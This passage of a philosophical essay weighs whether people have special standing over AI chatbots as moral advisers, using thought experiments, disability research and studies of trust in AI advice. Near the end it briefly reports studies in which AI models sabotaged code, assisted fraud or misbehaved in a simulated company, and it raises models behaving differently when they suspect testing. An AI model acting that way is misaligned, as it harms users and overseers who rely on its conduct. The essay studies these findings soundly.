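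Philosophers still argue about Lewis's reply. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* objects that the reply makes no progress with the original puzzle. Jackson has since rejected his own argument, and says in *Postscript on Qualia* that someone who knew enough about the physical world could in principle deduce what red is like. If he is right, Step 2 is false in principle, but this hardly helps a chatbot, because nobody has a complete physical description of a frightened man's brain.

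An older thought experiment fits the chatbot better than Mary does. In 1958 Herbert Feigl imagined a Martian who has no compassion or piety but can predict everything people will do and say at a ceremony for the war dead. Such a Martian would be quite a good adviser, because it could tell the relatives whether the father would guess the secret, what he would say, and whether he would forgive them. It might still not grasp how bad his loneliness would be. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* similarly says that other people's descriptions of durian, a strong-smelling fruit, don't tell you what it tastes like or how you would value it. But comparisons can convey some of this. If patients say that discovering a lie was worse than chemotherapy, the Martian can rank the two without having felt either. Real chatbots are far from able to predict everything people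 will say.

### What a reader can know

People often write to tell others what something was like. Karl Marlantes, who fought in Vietnam, wrote a book about going to war partly for young people thinking of enlisting. In *Knowing What It Is Like*, Cath (2024) explains how they could learn from it by separating three grades of knowledge of what an experience is like. A veteran like Marlantes has gold knowledge, which comes from the experience itself. An ambulance officer who has never been to war can have silver knowledge by using her own memories of shock and injury to imagine combat. Someone who has only read about war has bronze knowledge, which means knowing true answers about what it is like without having any similar experience to imagine it from.

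Step 2 is true of gold knowledge but false of bronze, and bronze knowledge can be extensive. Cath gives the example of Nancy Sherman, a philosopher who has interviewed hundreds of veterans and knows far more about war than most people who have never fought. Language models have presumably been trained on many memoirs by carers and patients, so they should have plenty of bronze knowledge. Silver knowledge requires having had similar experiences, so a system that has never felt anything has no silver knowledge.

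Most human advisers lack gold knowledge too. The aunt knows what it is like to hide a diagnosis, but the father's side of the secret matters most, and her husband was the one who could have told her about it. She can only imagine that side, perhaps from times when people hid other things from her. The chaplain may be no better placed. Even people who have had an experience may not grasp it vividly. Cath compares someone who has often been in a room but has severe aphantasia, the inability to form mental images, with someone who has only seen a photograph of the room but has an excellent visual imagination. The person who has seen only the photograph may be better at imagining what it is like to look around the room.

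Some experiences may be too simple to imagine from similar ones, the usual example being seeing red. Keeping a secret from a dying man should be easier to imagine, because it combines fear, tenderness, boredom and small practical lies, all of which most adults have known in other settings.

Readers also can't learn about experiences that nobody wrote down. A widow who regrets hiding her husband's illness may write an essay about it, while one who feels at peace with the same choice may never mention it. People who are very ill, ashamed or unable to write leave less text. A model trained on thousands of accounts could therefore still misrepresent how such secrets usually turn out. The chaplain has listened to many families who would never write about their experience. Her knowledge is also second-hand, but she can add it to the chatbot's advice.

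In *Towards Experience-Centered AI*, Gautam, Chandra and colleagues (2025) want developers to bring people's lived experience into the design and evaluation of AI systems. This could fill some of these gaps. A system that learned from interviews with a hundred widows, including contented ones, would still have only bronze knowledge, but it would describe the usual outcome more accurately.

### Choices that change the person who chooses

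Some choices are difficult because nobody can imagine the outcome well enough beforehand. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you what something is like, which you couldn't have known otherwise, and also changes what you care about. Her main real example is having a first child. Paul (2019) also imagines a friend who has become a vampire and tells you that you can't know what it is like until you become one too, so you can't compare the two lives. The friend's enthusiasm may not help much, since becoming a vampire may be what made her like it.

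The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* notes that some people must also make such choices for others, including whether someone else should have surgery to gain a sense. Suppose hearing parents are making this choice for their deaf baby. They don't know what it is like to grow up deaf. A man who has been deaf since birth does, but he doesn't know what it is like to grow up hearing. Neither he nor the parents can compare the two from experience, and a person who lost her hearing at thirty can't either, because she didn't grow up deaf.

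Several philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know in advance. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Nathaniel Sharadin points out that graduate students already know about having too little sleep and money. Paul replies to Harman that if someone's earlier experience was similar enough, parenthood wasn't transformative for her. This protects the definition but leaves open how many real choices fit it.

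Nomy Arpaly thinks the trouble is often poor imagination. Most people, for example, have never considered that if a giraffe drank hot coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the giraffe's stomach. People also trust their imaginations too much. A depressed woman's family may not believe her account of her illness because they can't imagine it, and a chatbot that took her word for it would give better advice than they would.

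Reports from many people can at least provide probabilities, though Sarah Moss has found a problem with these too. Suppose half of all women who have given birth describe it as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who declined an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural doesn't know that her own chance is 50 per cent. An AI system that has read thousands of reports could sort them by epidural choice, which a friend with two children could not. But it can't sort by the trait that matters for this woman if nobody recorded it.

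### Social position and standpoint theory

A person's place in society can make some things easier to see. A patient who needs an aide's help to reach the toilet soon learns which complaints are risky, while the consultant may think everyone on the ward is content. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, standpoint theorists hold that marginalised groups are better placed to notice certain things and ask certain questions, and that research on power should start from their lives. The philosopher Briana Toole states the underlying thesis more exactly: for some claims, whether you are in a position to know them depends partly on social facts about you.

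Wylie (2012), in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, says only that marginalised people may be better knowers in some respects. Standpoint theory does not imply that every patient understands hospitals better than every doctor. People also have to achieve a standpoint, often by comparing experiences and working out what they have in common. The patient may think she keeps quiet out of politeness until she talks to others who do the same. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, argues that people in dominant positions can achieve these standpoints too, and that men, for example, can achieve feminist ones.

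This makes step 2 too strong when applied to social position. If a consultant can learn what patients see, a chatbot may be able to learn much of it by reading. For example, it could warn the relatives that a man who depends on them for everything may not tell them what he thinks of their plan.

People have to discover a problem before anyone can write about it clearly. In the 1970s, American women who compared their experiences at work helped to establish the term "sexual harassment". A model trained only on earlier text would have had novels about office flirtation and resignations for "personal reasons" in its training data, but not the concept that connected them. People who experience a problem still have this advantage over a model when the problem doesn't have a name yet. An AI system that collected their complaints as they made them might also detect the pattern.

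### How outsiders misjudge life with a disability

Research on disability provides the best evidence that people misjudge lives they haven't lived. For *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Among those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent described their quality of life as good or excellent, although most outside observers would think such lives undesirable. The majority was small, though, and interviews with disabled people can't measure how wrong outsiders are.

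Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, cites a more direct comparison. Among people paralysed by high spinal injuries, 86 per cent rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17 per cent of emergency doctors, nurses and technicians expected life with such an injury to be average or better. Not Dead Yet, which campaigns against assisted suicide, compiled the list containing these figures, so the list may omit less favourable findings. Even so, the medical staff's pessimism is striking. Perhaps they were thinking of patients in the first hours after an accident rather than ten years later.

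Patients might use the scales differently from healthy people. Someone who rates her health 7 out of 10 may be comparing herself with others her age. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports evidence that this can't be the main explanation. A better explanation is that healthy people think only about what a disability would change, a mistake known as the focusing illusion. A man who imagines using a wheelchair thinks about stairs and forgets that he could still see his friends and do crosswords. Healthy people also underestimate how far they would adapt.

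These findings support step 1, because decisions about treatment can depend on what such a life is like, but they count against step 2. The emergency staff were wrong because they thought about the wrong things, and a survey result can correct that without anyone becoming paralysed. A chatbot that cited the 86 per cent would give better guidance than a nurse who relied on imagination. But a chatbot might have learned the outsiders' pessimism from what they wrote. Researchers could check this by asking models to predict how disabled people rate their own lives.

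Insiders' ratings are also hard to interpret. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the muscle-wasting disease ALS who live with a feeding tube, found that they answered questions about quality of life by reporting the good things they still experienced. If so, a high rating doesn't mean that the illness does them little harm. *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, a review of 39 studies, found that these adults rated their own lives higher than carers and other proxies rated them. The review suggests that the adults may have fewer experiences to compare, while their carers may be judging by their own lives. The explanation about carers fits the focusing illusion, but the one about limited experience could be used to dismiss almost anyone's contentment.

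One person's experience can also mislead another. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* summarises earlier research which found that some people's wellbeing declines over the long term after they become disabled. The decline tends to be steeper for people who become disabled in youth or old age than in mid-life. A cheerful man who lost the use of his legs at forty may therefore give an eighty-year-old woman too hopeful a picture, even if he is honest.

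People who share an experience and agree about what it is like can also disagree about what is right. *Disability, discrimination and death* considers doctors who can treat only one of two newborns, one of whom will never walk. Surveys of disabled people may persuade the doctors that this baby's life would be well worth living. But the argument for choosing the other baby depends on whether being able to walk generally makes a life better and whether it is fair to choose on that basis. Two equally happy wheelchair users could disagree on both questions.

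### Trials of peer support

Some health services employ people who have been through an illness to help others who have it. In 2013 Veronica Pitt and colleagues reviewed 11 randomised trials of such peer workers in mental health services for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. They found no significant difference in clients' quality of life, symptoms or satisfaction between peer workers and professionals who did similar jobs. If shared experience greatly improved advice, we might expect the peer workers to have done better.

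A later trial tested whether a peer adds anything to written advice. Sonia Johnson and colleagues (2018) recruited 441 people in England who were leaving the care of mental health crisis teams. Everyone received a workbook about staying well. Half got it by post, and the other half were also offered up to ten sessions with a peer worker. Within a year, 29 per cent of those offered sessions had returned to acute care, compared with 38 per cent of those who got only the workbook.

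A workbook seems to help more when someone works through it with the patient, but this trial didn't test helpers who had never been ill. Pitt's review suggests that they might have done about as well. These trials measured health and satisfaction, not whether anyone made better moral decisions, so they are only indirect evidence about the aunt. They give some reason to think that people value her advice partly because she comes round and talks.

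### AI consciousness

According to step 3, an AI system hasn't gone through what the aunt has. Many people would add that it hasn't gone through anything, because it isn't conscious. In *Dubito Ergo Sum*, Dörfler and Cuthbert argue that AI lacks the sensory grounding of human knowledge and can't understand or doubt itself. Others think consciousness depends on how a system processes information, in which case a machine could have it. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues compared AI systems with the requirements for consciousness in several scientific theories. They found no strong candidate among the systems of that time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one. AI has changed a great deal since then, and the theories still conflict.

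Asking an AI system whether it feels anything doesn't help. Its training data includes many human descriptions of feelings, so it could produce convincing ones whether or not it felt anything. Developers can also train it to claim or deny that it is conscious.

The relatives don't have to settle this question to decide how much weight to give the chatbot's advice. Even a conscious chatbot would not have lived a human life. It has never waited for a scan or watched a parent grow weaker. If it has experiences, they might be very unlike ours, and it would know more about being an AI system than about being a husband. Consciousness could still make some difference, because a system that had felt something like fear or loss could have a little silver knowledge of the father's situation, while one that felt nothing could have only bronze.

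Cath's account also suggests that a chatbot should not tell the aunt "I know what it's like". People normally take those words to mean that the speaker has had the experience, so they would mislead her. The chatbot could truthfully say that many carers describe the evenings as the worst part.

### What testimony can carry

There is a dilemma for step 4. If the aunt can't put her knowledge into words, she can't give it to the relatives or to an AI system. If she can, a written account would seem to do just as well as asking her. She escapes the dilemma to the extent that she can keep using abilities she can't hand over. For example, she can imagine those evenings and use that to answer the question about the grandson, and the others can hear her answer without being able to imagine the evenings as she does.

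Testimony works best for memories of particular events. Boyle's *Learning from the past* distinguishes episodic memory, which is memory of events a person has lived through, from semantic memory, which holds general knowledge. The aunt can tell the relatives that her husband asked about his passport, and once they type that into the chatbot, it has the fact too. But she may still be able to think back to that night and remember something she had never thought worth mentioning, such as that he was looking out of the window when he asked.

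People can also pass on what they see from their social position once they have found the words for it, provided others believe them. Practical skill is harder to pass on. The aunt can advise the relatives to stop talking when the father gets tired, but they need practice to recognise the moment. AI systems can practise too, and AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, improved by playing against itself. But nobody can score a conversation with a dying man the way a game of Go is scored, by who won.

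Testimony can't give anyone gold knowledge of what something is like. How much else it conveys depends on the listener. The relatives have all lied to someone they loved, so they can use the aunt's story to imagine doing so for months. They could do the same with a stranger's story that the chatbot found, but they couldn't ask the stranger about the grandson.

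## Standing to advise

If the aunt says "you should tell him", the relatives will probably think about it. If a visitor at the next bed says the same words, they may feel that she has no right to. The visitor may also have nursed a dying husband, and her advice may be just as correct, but she lacks the standing to advise this family.

People gain and lose standing in ordinary ways. The aunt has it because she is family and will have to live with the outcome. The chaplain isn't family, but the relatives asked for her advice, which is often enough. An uncle who says "tell him" while hiding his own illness from his wife can expect the reply "you of all people". The father's business partner may have no standing if he wants the father told only to get some papers signed. A lack of standing doesn't make "tell him" bad advice, and relatives who reject it because of who gave it may make a worse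 decision.

By these measures a chatbot does fairly well. The relatives asked for its advice, so they can't accuse it of interfering, as they could if it had listened in through a phone and offered an opinion unasked. It has never hidden a diagnosis from a spouse, and it won't inherit anything. Some philosophers think that moral advice requires more than this.

### Sparrow's argument from moral authority

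Robert Sparrow argued in *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021) that we shouldn't follow moral advice from a machine. The ethicist Nikolaj Møller explains the argument in a 2022 Media Evolution essay, *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability*. The argument starts from a difference between factual and moral advice. Most people would believe a financial adviser who says that one loan costs less than another, but hardly anyone would take a stranger's word, even a moral philosopher's, that they ought to tell a dying man the truth.

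Sparrow thinks we should follow moral advice only from someone with moral authority, which requires wisdom, compassion and trustworthiness. We recognise these qualities from a person's face, tone of voice and body language. An AI system lacks these signs, so on this view it can't have moral authority.

Møller rejects every step. Readers often judge an author wise from a book alone, and a paralysed veteran who speaks through a machine can show compassion by what he says. Someone can also rely on a friend's word that a third person is wise. Møller then imagines Henry, a shy man with a stutter who has excellent judgement about Christian morality but no air of authority. People who know his judgement is excellent have reason to follow his advice, so Møller concludes that good judgement is what matters.

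The veteran is a good counterexample to the claim about faces and voices. But Sparrow also writes, as quoted by the philosopher Christine Susienka in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), that "Ethics is personal in a way that science is not", and that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the speaker's life history. The example doesn't challenge this, because the veteran has a life history, as authors do. Giving a chatbot a warm voice wouldn't help it much. A person's tone is evidence of compassion because compassion tends to produce it, whereas a developer can pick a warm voice for any product.

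A life history might matter only as evidence of good judgement. Møller could accept that, since he counts relevant moral experience as a credential, along with freedom from bias. A long record of good advice might then take its place. But Sparrow's word "force" suggests that a life history is more than evidence. "It will be a terrible night, and you should do it anyway" comes better from someone who has had such a night. Having had one affects how hard an adviser may push more than whether the advice is sound.

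Sound reasons often need no authority behind them. If the chatbot points out that the father asked his nurse how long people usually stay on the ward, the relatives can see for themselves why that matters. Authority becomes important when they can't check the advice, for instance when an adviser assures them that the father is strong enough to bear the news.

### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka defends a different role for humans. She considers grave decisions, such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, that an AI system makes exactly as human experts would. She argues that the person concerned still loses recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's 1977 term for the respect that people deserve simply as moral agents. Showing this respect requires someone to bear the moral weight of the decision, which means endorsing it for this particular person,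 knowing what it will do to his life, and taking responsibility for it.

In Susienka's view, an AI system can't do this, because it has no emotions or self-consciousness and doesn't share the human vulnerability that can give rise to compassion. The doctor who tells the father that nothing more can be done will one day be a patient herself. Susienka also objects that statistical systems assess a person by what happened to people like him. That objection seems weaker, because doctors rely on such statistics too, and a chatbot can take account of whatever the relatives tell it about this man.

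Her argument is about the people who decide. If the relatives ask a chatbot, argue about its answer and then make up their own minds, people who love the father have still borne the weight of the decision. They would fail him if they later explained their silence by saying that the chatbot had told them to keep quiet, but they would fail him in the same way if they said this about the chaplain. So her argument limits how the relatives may use advice, but gives little reason to restrict who may give it.

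But advice can turn into a decision without anyone intending it. Susienka's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict who will reoffend. Its makers didn't mean it to be used alone, but she reports that it often has been. Having a human check the output may not help much. Susienka cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warns that such people may be reluctant to overrule a system and may end up mainly taking the blame for it. Exhausted relatives might also treat a chatbot's answer as final, though they might do the same with a confident consultant's.

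People don't always feel the weight of the decisions they make, either. A judge who passes forty sentences in a morning may feel very little about any of them, and Susienka would count that as a failure. She would also let people choose an AI judge, for example because human courts had treated them unfairly. If a defendant can give up his claim to a human decision, the father presumably can too.

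### Answering for advice

The value of advice depends partly on who gives it. Suppose the relatives tell the father, and he turns to the wall and stops eating. They can go back to the chaplain and ask why she was so sure. She can explain herself, apologise, and be more careful with the next family, and the hospital can discipline her if she was careless. A chatbot can also explain its answer and produce an apology, but it loses nothing if it was wrong. The company that runs it can lose customers or a lawsuit, though probably nobody there knows about the father.

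Accountability gives the chaplain a reason to take care, though thorough testing might make an AI system's advice just as careful. It also gives the family someone who owes them an answer, which testing can't provide. A human adviser therefore passes the role test when the family can reasonably want advice from someone who will answer for it. Many human advisers don't meet this condition. A newspaper columnist may never hear how things turned out, and a friend may stop answering the phone. Fear of blame can also make advice worse, since a nervous chaplain is safest saying that the decision is entirely the family's.

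### Deference to a moral adviser

The relatives might do what the chaplain or the chatbot recommends. Moral deference means adopting a moral view because an adviser holds it, without understanding the reasons. In 2009 the philosopher Sarah McGrath asked why this seems odd when deference on other subjects doesn't. It seems normal to trust a timetable, but strange to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend says so.

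Alison Hills's explanation is that deference can provide moral knowledge but not moral understanding. Someone who has only been told that she shouldn't steal from a friend can't work out what to do in a slightly different case. Landes and colleagues review other explanations. Iskra Fileva argues that everyone owes it to their community to use their own moral judgement, so people who always defer are leaving the work to others. Robert Howell argues that a person who acts on someone else's judgement may do the right thing without developing any virtue.

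Paulina Sliwa, however, argued in 2012 that relying on someone else's moral judgement isn't defective in itself, and that people do it whenever they take moral advice. Her argument is most convincing when people have good reason to distrust their own judgement. A daughter who knows she is too frightened to think clearly may be wise to do what the chaplain suggests.

Neither side of this debate gives human advisers an advantage. If "the chaplain said so" is a poor reason to tell the father, so is "the chatbot said so", and for the same reason. If the daughter may rely on a chaplain with good judgement, she may also rely on an AI system with equally good judgement, provided she can recognise it. That could be difficult, because the chatbot's record on questions like hers is much harder to see than that of a chaplain she may have watched with other families for weeks.

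Landes and colleagues contrast deference with inspiration, in which a remark prompts someone to work out the answer for herself. They imagine a biologist whose colleague jokes, every time they meet, that she has messed up the statistics in her new paper. One day the joke makes her think back, and she finds a real mistake that the colleague knew nothing about. A chatbot could help the relatives in this way without moral authority or even understanding. If it asks whether the father has hinted at what he wants to know, and his sister remembers a hint, the family's reason for telling him is what she remembers. The adviser still has to seem worth listening to, because the biologist could easily have laughed at the joke and forgotten it.

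### Moral skill and the questioning assistant

Even good advice might do harm over time. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that moral judgement is a skill people acquire through practice, so they could lose it by leaving hard questions to machines. Landes and colleagues compare this to the way navigation apps can weaken people's sense of direction. That matters little while the phone works. They think losing moral skill would be worse, because being able to judge what is right is valuable in itself and no other skill makes up for its loss.

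The comparison with navigation is suggestive, but it isn't evidence that moral skill fades in the same way. Landes and colleagues also mention a study in which professional Go players improved after observing how AI programs play, though those players still had to choose their own moves. Giubilini and Savulescu expected their software to increase people's moral autonomy. The effect probably depends on whether users think about the advice or just follow it. Someone who takes every problem to a priest also risks losing moral skill, but a chatbot is available at any hour, even for minor quarrels, so it could replace far more practice.

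In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed avoiding this problem with an AI system that questions users instead of telling them what to do. It resembles the "Socratic" assistant that Rodríguez-López and Rueda favoured as a moral expert. Such a system might ask the relatives what they would want in the father's place, and how they would explain themselves if he found out. If they said honesty mattered most to them, it could ask how keeping the secret fits with that. Landes and colleagues consider this the most promising design for helping people become better moral agents.

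One weakness of the design is that questions can be leading. "Are you sure you want to deny him the chance to say goodbye?" leaves little doubt about the expected answer. Even neutral questions depend on a judgement about what matters, so an assistant with poor moral sensitivity would ask the wrong ones. Landes and colleagues also admit that reflection is tiring and that following advice is easier. Users who tire of questions can open another chatbot that will just answer. The proposal therefore suits people who want to get better at moral thinking, but may not suit relatives who haven't slept for two days and need someone to say "ask him in the morning".

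It also takes away one of the chaplain's apparent advantages. She may do much of her best work by asking questions, and asking a family questions requires less authority than telling them what to do.

### Trust in artificial moral advisers

People tend to trust human moral advisers more than AI ones. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, report four experiments with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. In one, 1,008 participants read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers won't find and kill everyone in the cellar. They then read advice that supposedly came from either a human expert or an AI system, with the reasons worded the same for both. Some advisers said that killing one person would have better consequences, and others said that killing is just wrong.

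Participants trusted the AI advisers less than human ones and were less willing to rely on their advice about other issues. They also said they would blame someone more for following an AI adviser. Another 1,030 people gave similar answers when some of the dilemmas were less extreme, such as whether a woman should spend a week building houses for charity or with her lonely, housebound mother. Even participants who agreed with an AI adviser expected to agree with it less in future than they would with a human.

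Part of the distrust may come from what people expect AI systems to say. In a further experiment, 377 participants compared four unlabelled advisers and guessed which was most likely to be an AI. Nearly half (48.5 per cent, against 25 per cent expected by chance) chose the one that always recommended killing one person to save more. Participants also trusted that adviser less than the one that always refused. Everett says in the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* that trust depends on a system's accuracy and also on whether people feel comfortable with its moral reasoning.

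One result favours AI advisers. In Myers and Everett's second experiment, recommending a killing reduced trust in human advisers more than in AI advisers, after allowing for whether participants agreed with the advice. Myers and Everett suggest that an AI system could raise options that people avoid mentioning for fear of looking bad. A man who asks whether another round of treatment for his brother is worth it may sound as if he wants his brother to die, while a chatbot can ask without giving that impression.

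These participants rated trust on a single question after reading a sentence or two of stock advice, so the results may not carry over to a long conversation with a current chatbot. Meincke and colleagues found that people who had read both advisers' answers had a much weaker preference for a human. Distrust also doesn't seem to make people resist the advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), participants rated a human philosopher as more reliable than GPT-4o, but the same advice persuaded them equally whether it was attributed to the philosopher or to GPT-4o.

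Two further experiments in that paper tested whether people were weighing the chatbot's reasons. In one, the researchers told the chatbot to give some participants useless advice at first. It recommended interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work. This made its later moral advice no less persuasive. In the other, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, although absurd reasons may have put people off. The researchers conclude that people defer to each answer if it seems good enough. That is a problem for anyone who hopes a chatbot can do without authority because users will judge its reasons for themselves.

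### Where people accept AI in moral roles

People's attitudes also depend on the job the AI is given. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants often agreed with a robot's advice but refused to trust its moral reasoning. One called it "useful for intel". But in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) found across five studies that people rated AI more highly than humans at upholding moral rules that someone else had already settled. An example of such work is checking that a clothing company's suppliers don't use forced labour.

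Participants preferred AI for this work because they thought it had no ulterior motives. Having no stake in the outcome is a kind of standing that the father's business partner lacks. People might therefore welcome a system that checks whether staff have asked each patient how much he wants to know, but object if it decides what to tell him. The company selling the system may have motives of its own, though.

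Impressions of moral authority can also depend on presentation. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (Liew, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 758 people who imagined asking a chatbot about moral dilemmas. Those who saw it as more humanlike or more alive also tended to see it as acting on its own, and in turn as more moral. The survey can't establish cause and effect. But PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* reports a study in which a warm chatbot generally seemed more trustworthy in minor cases, while a competent one seemed more morally capable in serious ones. A developer might then gain users' trust by changing a chatbot's manner without changing its advice.

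### Whether people are right to prefer a human

Myers and Everett set aside whether people *should* trust artificial moral advisers, and their results can't settle it. Some families would trust a male doctor over a female doctor who told them the same thing, but that wouldn't mean she lacked standing to advise them. Similarly, the fact that many people prefer human advisers isn't enough to justify the preference.

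Some reasons for the preference could be mistaken. If people distrust a chatbot because they think its good answers are flukes, a long record of good answers should change their minds. Other reasons would hold even if its advice were proven to be as good as the chaplain's. The relatives may want an adviser who will answer to them afterwards, or one who has been through such a night herself. These are reasonable things to want, but the chatbot might give better advice, and the relatives would then have to choose whether that matters more.

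A preference can also count without being well founded. If the father would feel humiliated to learn that his family had discussed his death with a chatbot, that is a reason to ask the chaplain instead, even if he couldn't say what was wrong with the chatbot's advice. This reason depends entirely on how he feels, so it may not apply to other people. His granddaughter, who asks a chatbot about most things, might mind much more if the family had discussed her with the chaplain.

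## What AI developers sought from human moral advisers

Some chatbot companies have also been asking clergy for moral advice. In late March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, invited about 15 Christian thinkers to its headquarters for two days. The Washington Post's *Can a chatbot have a soul?* (2026) reports that they came from Catholic and Protestant churches, universities and business. Staff asked them how to guide Claude's moral development and how it should respond to people who might harm themselves or who are grieving, which priests have centuries of practice with. Another question was what attitude Claude should take to its own shutdown, though nobody has experience with the shutdown of a chatbot. The group also discussed whether Claude could be called a "child of God".

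### What the companies asked for

In May, Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* described talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. They discussed moral formation, which is how a person develops good character. Developers reinforce some of the habits a model picks up from its training text and discourage others. Anthropic wanted to know which traits to encourage and how good character can hold up under pressure, such as when a user keeps pushing for the answer they want.

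Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah and his colleagues also wanted the scholars to consider whether AI systems might be conscious, according to *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi who attended the talks in April, thought the staff treated Claude as a conscious being. But Charles Camosy, a professor of medical humanities who also took part, says in The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic is turning to religion to shape Claude's values* that nobody tried to push participants towards a view, and that he decided current models have no significant moral status.

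Less is public about other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic took part in a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York that spring, with Hindu, Sikh, Baha'i, Greek Orthodox, Mormon and other groups. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) reports that Joanna Shields, a former technology executive who helps lead the project, wants it to produce norms that companies will follow. People from Meta, Google and Amazon have met with the Vatican, and Microsoft has been active in religious outreach, according to The Korea Times' *Tech companies turn to religion to make AI moral* (2026).

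### What happens to the advice

Anthropic hopes the talks might inform the values it trains Claude to have, the behaviours it tests for, and Claude's constitution, a long document that sets out how Claude should behave. The May post doesn't list the groups or name any passage of the constitution that changed because of the talks. Many participants signed nondisclosure agreements covering Anthropic's unpublished research.

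Some of the advisers were also unsure what would come of the meetings. In Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who attended a meeting in March, said everyone there wanted to listen, but there was also a question of what to do with the information afterwards.

### From a mentor to a reminder tool

Anthropic has described one experiment that grew out of a session with scholars who work on both neuroscience and character formation. Participants kept returning to how people help others become good. A mentor can act as an external conscience, a safe person to turn to when you are under pressure to go against your own values. Anthropic's researchers wondered whether something similar would help a model, so they gave Claude a tool it could call in the middle of a task to get a brief reminder of its own ethical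 commitments.

Reminding a model of something it already knows may be useful, because models that give good answers about right and wrong can still act badly when they have work to do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which models could send emails and read sensitive information inside an imaginary company. Models that had done well on ordinary safety tests misbehaved once they had this freedom and conflicting goals. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* listed new cases of leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. People have the same weakness. A nurse who knows she should report her own mistake may let it pass at the end of a shift, until a colleague asks whether she has filled in the form.

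Anthropic says that Claude called the tool just before actions with serious consequences and often noted its own conflict of interest. Misaligned behaviour was "markedly lower" on several internal evaluations when the tool was built into Claude's decision process. This is encouraging, but the post gives no figures and doesn't name the evaluations. "Markedly lower" could mean a fall from 40 per cent to 10 or from 2 per cent to 1, and these would matter very differently.

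Anthropic also says that it had not yet separated the effect of the reminder from the effect of pausing to reflect. A third version of the experiment could do this with a tool that only tells Claude to stop and think. In an invented example, Claude misbehaves in 20 per cent of runs without a tool, 9 per cent with the pause and 8 per cent with the reminder. Pausing would then account for 11 of the 12 percentage points of improvement, and the content of the reminder for only one. A model might also behave better because it guesses from the presence of an ethics tool that someone is testing it.

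The company promised more results soon, but its *Alignment Science Blog* listed no follow-up on the tool as of July 2026. The company could have published one elsewhere.

In a different experiment, reported in *Emergent Alignment* (2026), researchers further trained models that earlier training had made misaligned, using a question that prompted them to assess their own ethics. This brought every version back to good behaviour. The main question was based on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots, and the alternatives included what Jesus would do and what a reasonable, law-abiding person would do. The choice of question made almost no difference. This method changes the model itself, while Anthropic's tool only reminds the model during a task, so the result may not apply to the tool. If it does, it suggests that the useful part of the scholars' idea was the habit of checking yourself, and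 that whose ethics Claude used for the check mattered little.

### Which human contribution this was

The mentor idea looks most like inherited scholarship, and Claude's training text presumably includes a great deal about mentors, confessors and the sponsors who help people stay sober. The idea wasn't a moral intuition, because nobody was judging a case. Some of the scholars may have had a mentor or been one, but Anthropic doesn't mention it.

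So a model could probably have retrieved the idea of an external conscience. Claude might not have suggested it, though, and Anthropic doesn't report having asked. This would be easy to test by describing the problem to a version of Claude that wasn't trained on the post and asking for twenty ideas from research on character. Even if the external conscience came eleventh on the list, the staff might have passed over it. They noticed it in the meeting because the conversation kept coming back to it. The scholars may have contributed a sense of which idea was worth trying, which the long machine-made checklists in Zhu and Lazar's study seemed to lack.

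The tool also leaves out much of what a mentor does. A good mentor may notice that you haven't called for a month, or tell you that one of your principles is wrong. The tool reminds Claude of its existing commitments, but a reminder can't correct a bad commitment.

A smaller example is better evidence of a distinctive human contribution. Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads the work on Claude's character, said in W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* that someone had pointed out that Claude "tiptoes around religion" when it discusses grief. Claude may not mention religion unless the user does. The silence is presumably meant as tact, but a widow who prays every evening could take it to mean that her faith has nothing to do with her loss. Claude was badly placed to notice the omission because it was the one making it. The person who noticed passes the information test, at least until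 Anthropic fixes the problem. Askell didn't say who the person was or whether anything had changed.

In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), a speech at the Vatican in May, Olah says that every leading AI company is under commercial and geopolitical pressure, and that pride and ambition influence its staff too. He wants critics whom those incentives can't sway, which has little to do with what the advisers know. Such criticism counts as a contribution under the role test. Claude could make the same criticisms of Anthropic, but Anthropic trained it, so outsiders would have reason to wonder what it had learned not to criticise. Geng Qingwen (耿庆文), in *AI能否把信仰变成道德模型*, a column in the Singapore newspaper Zaobao, similarly thinks religion is most valuable when it makes companies examine their speed, power and responsibility, and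 less valuable as training material.

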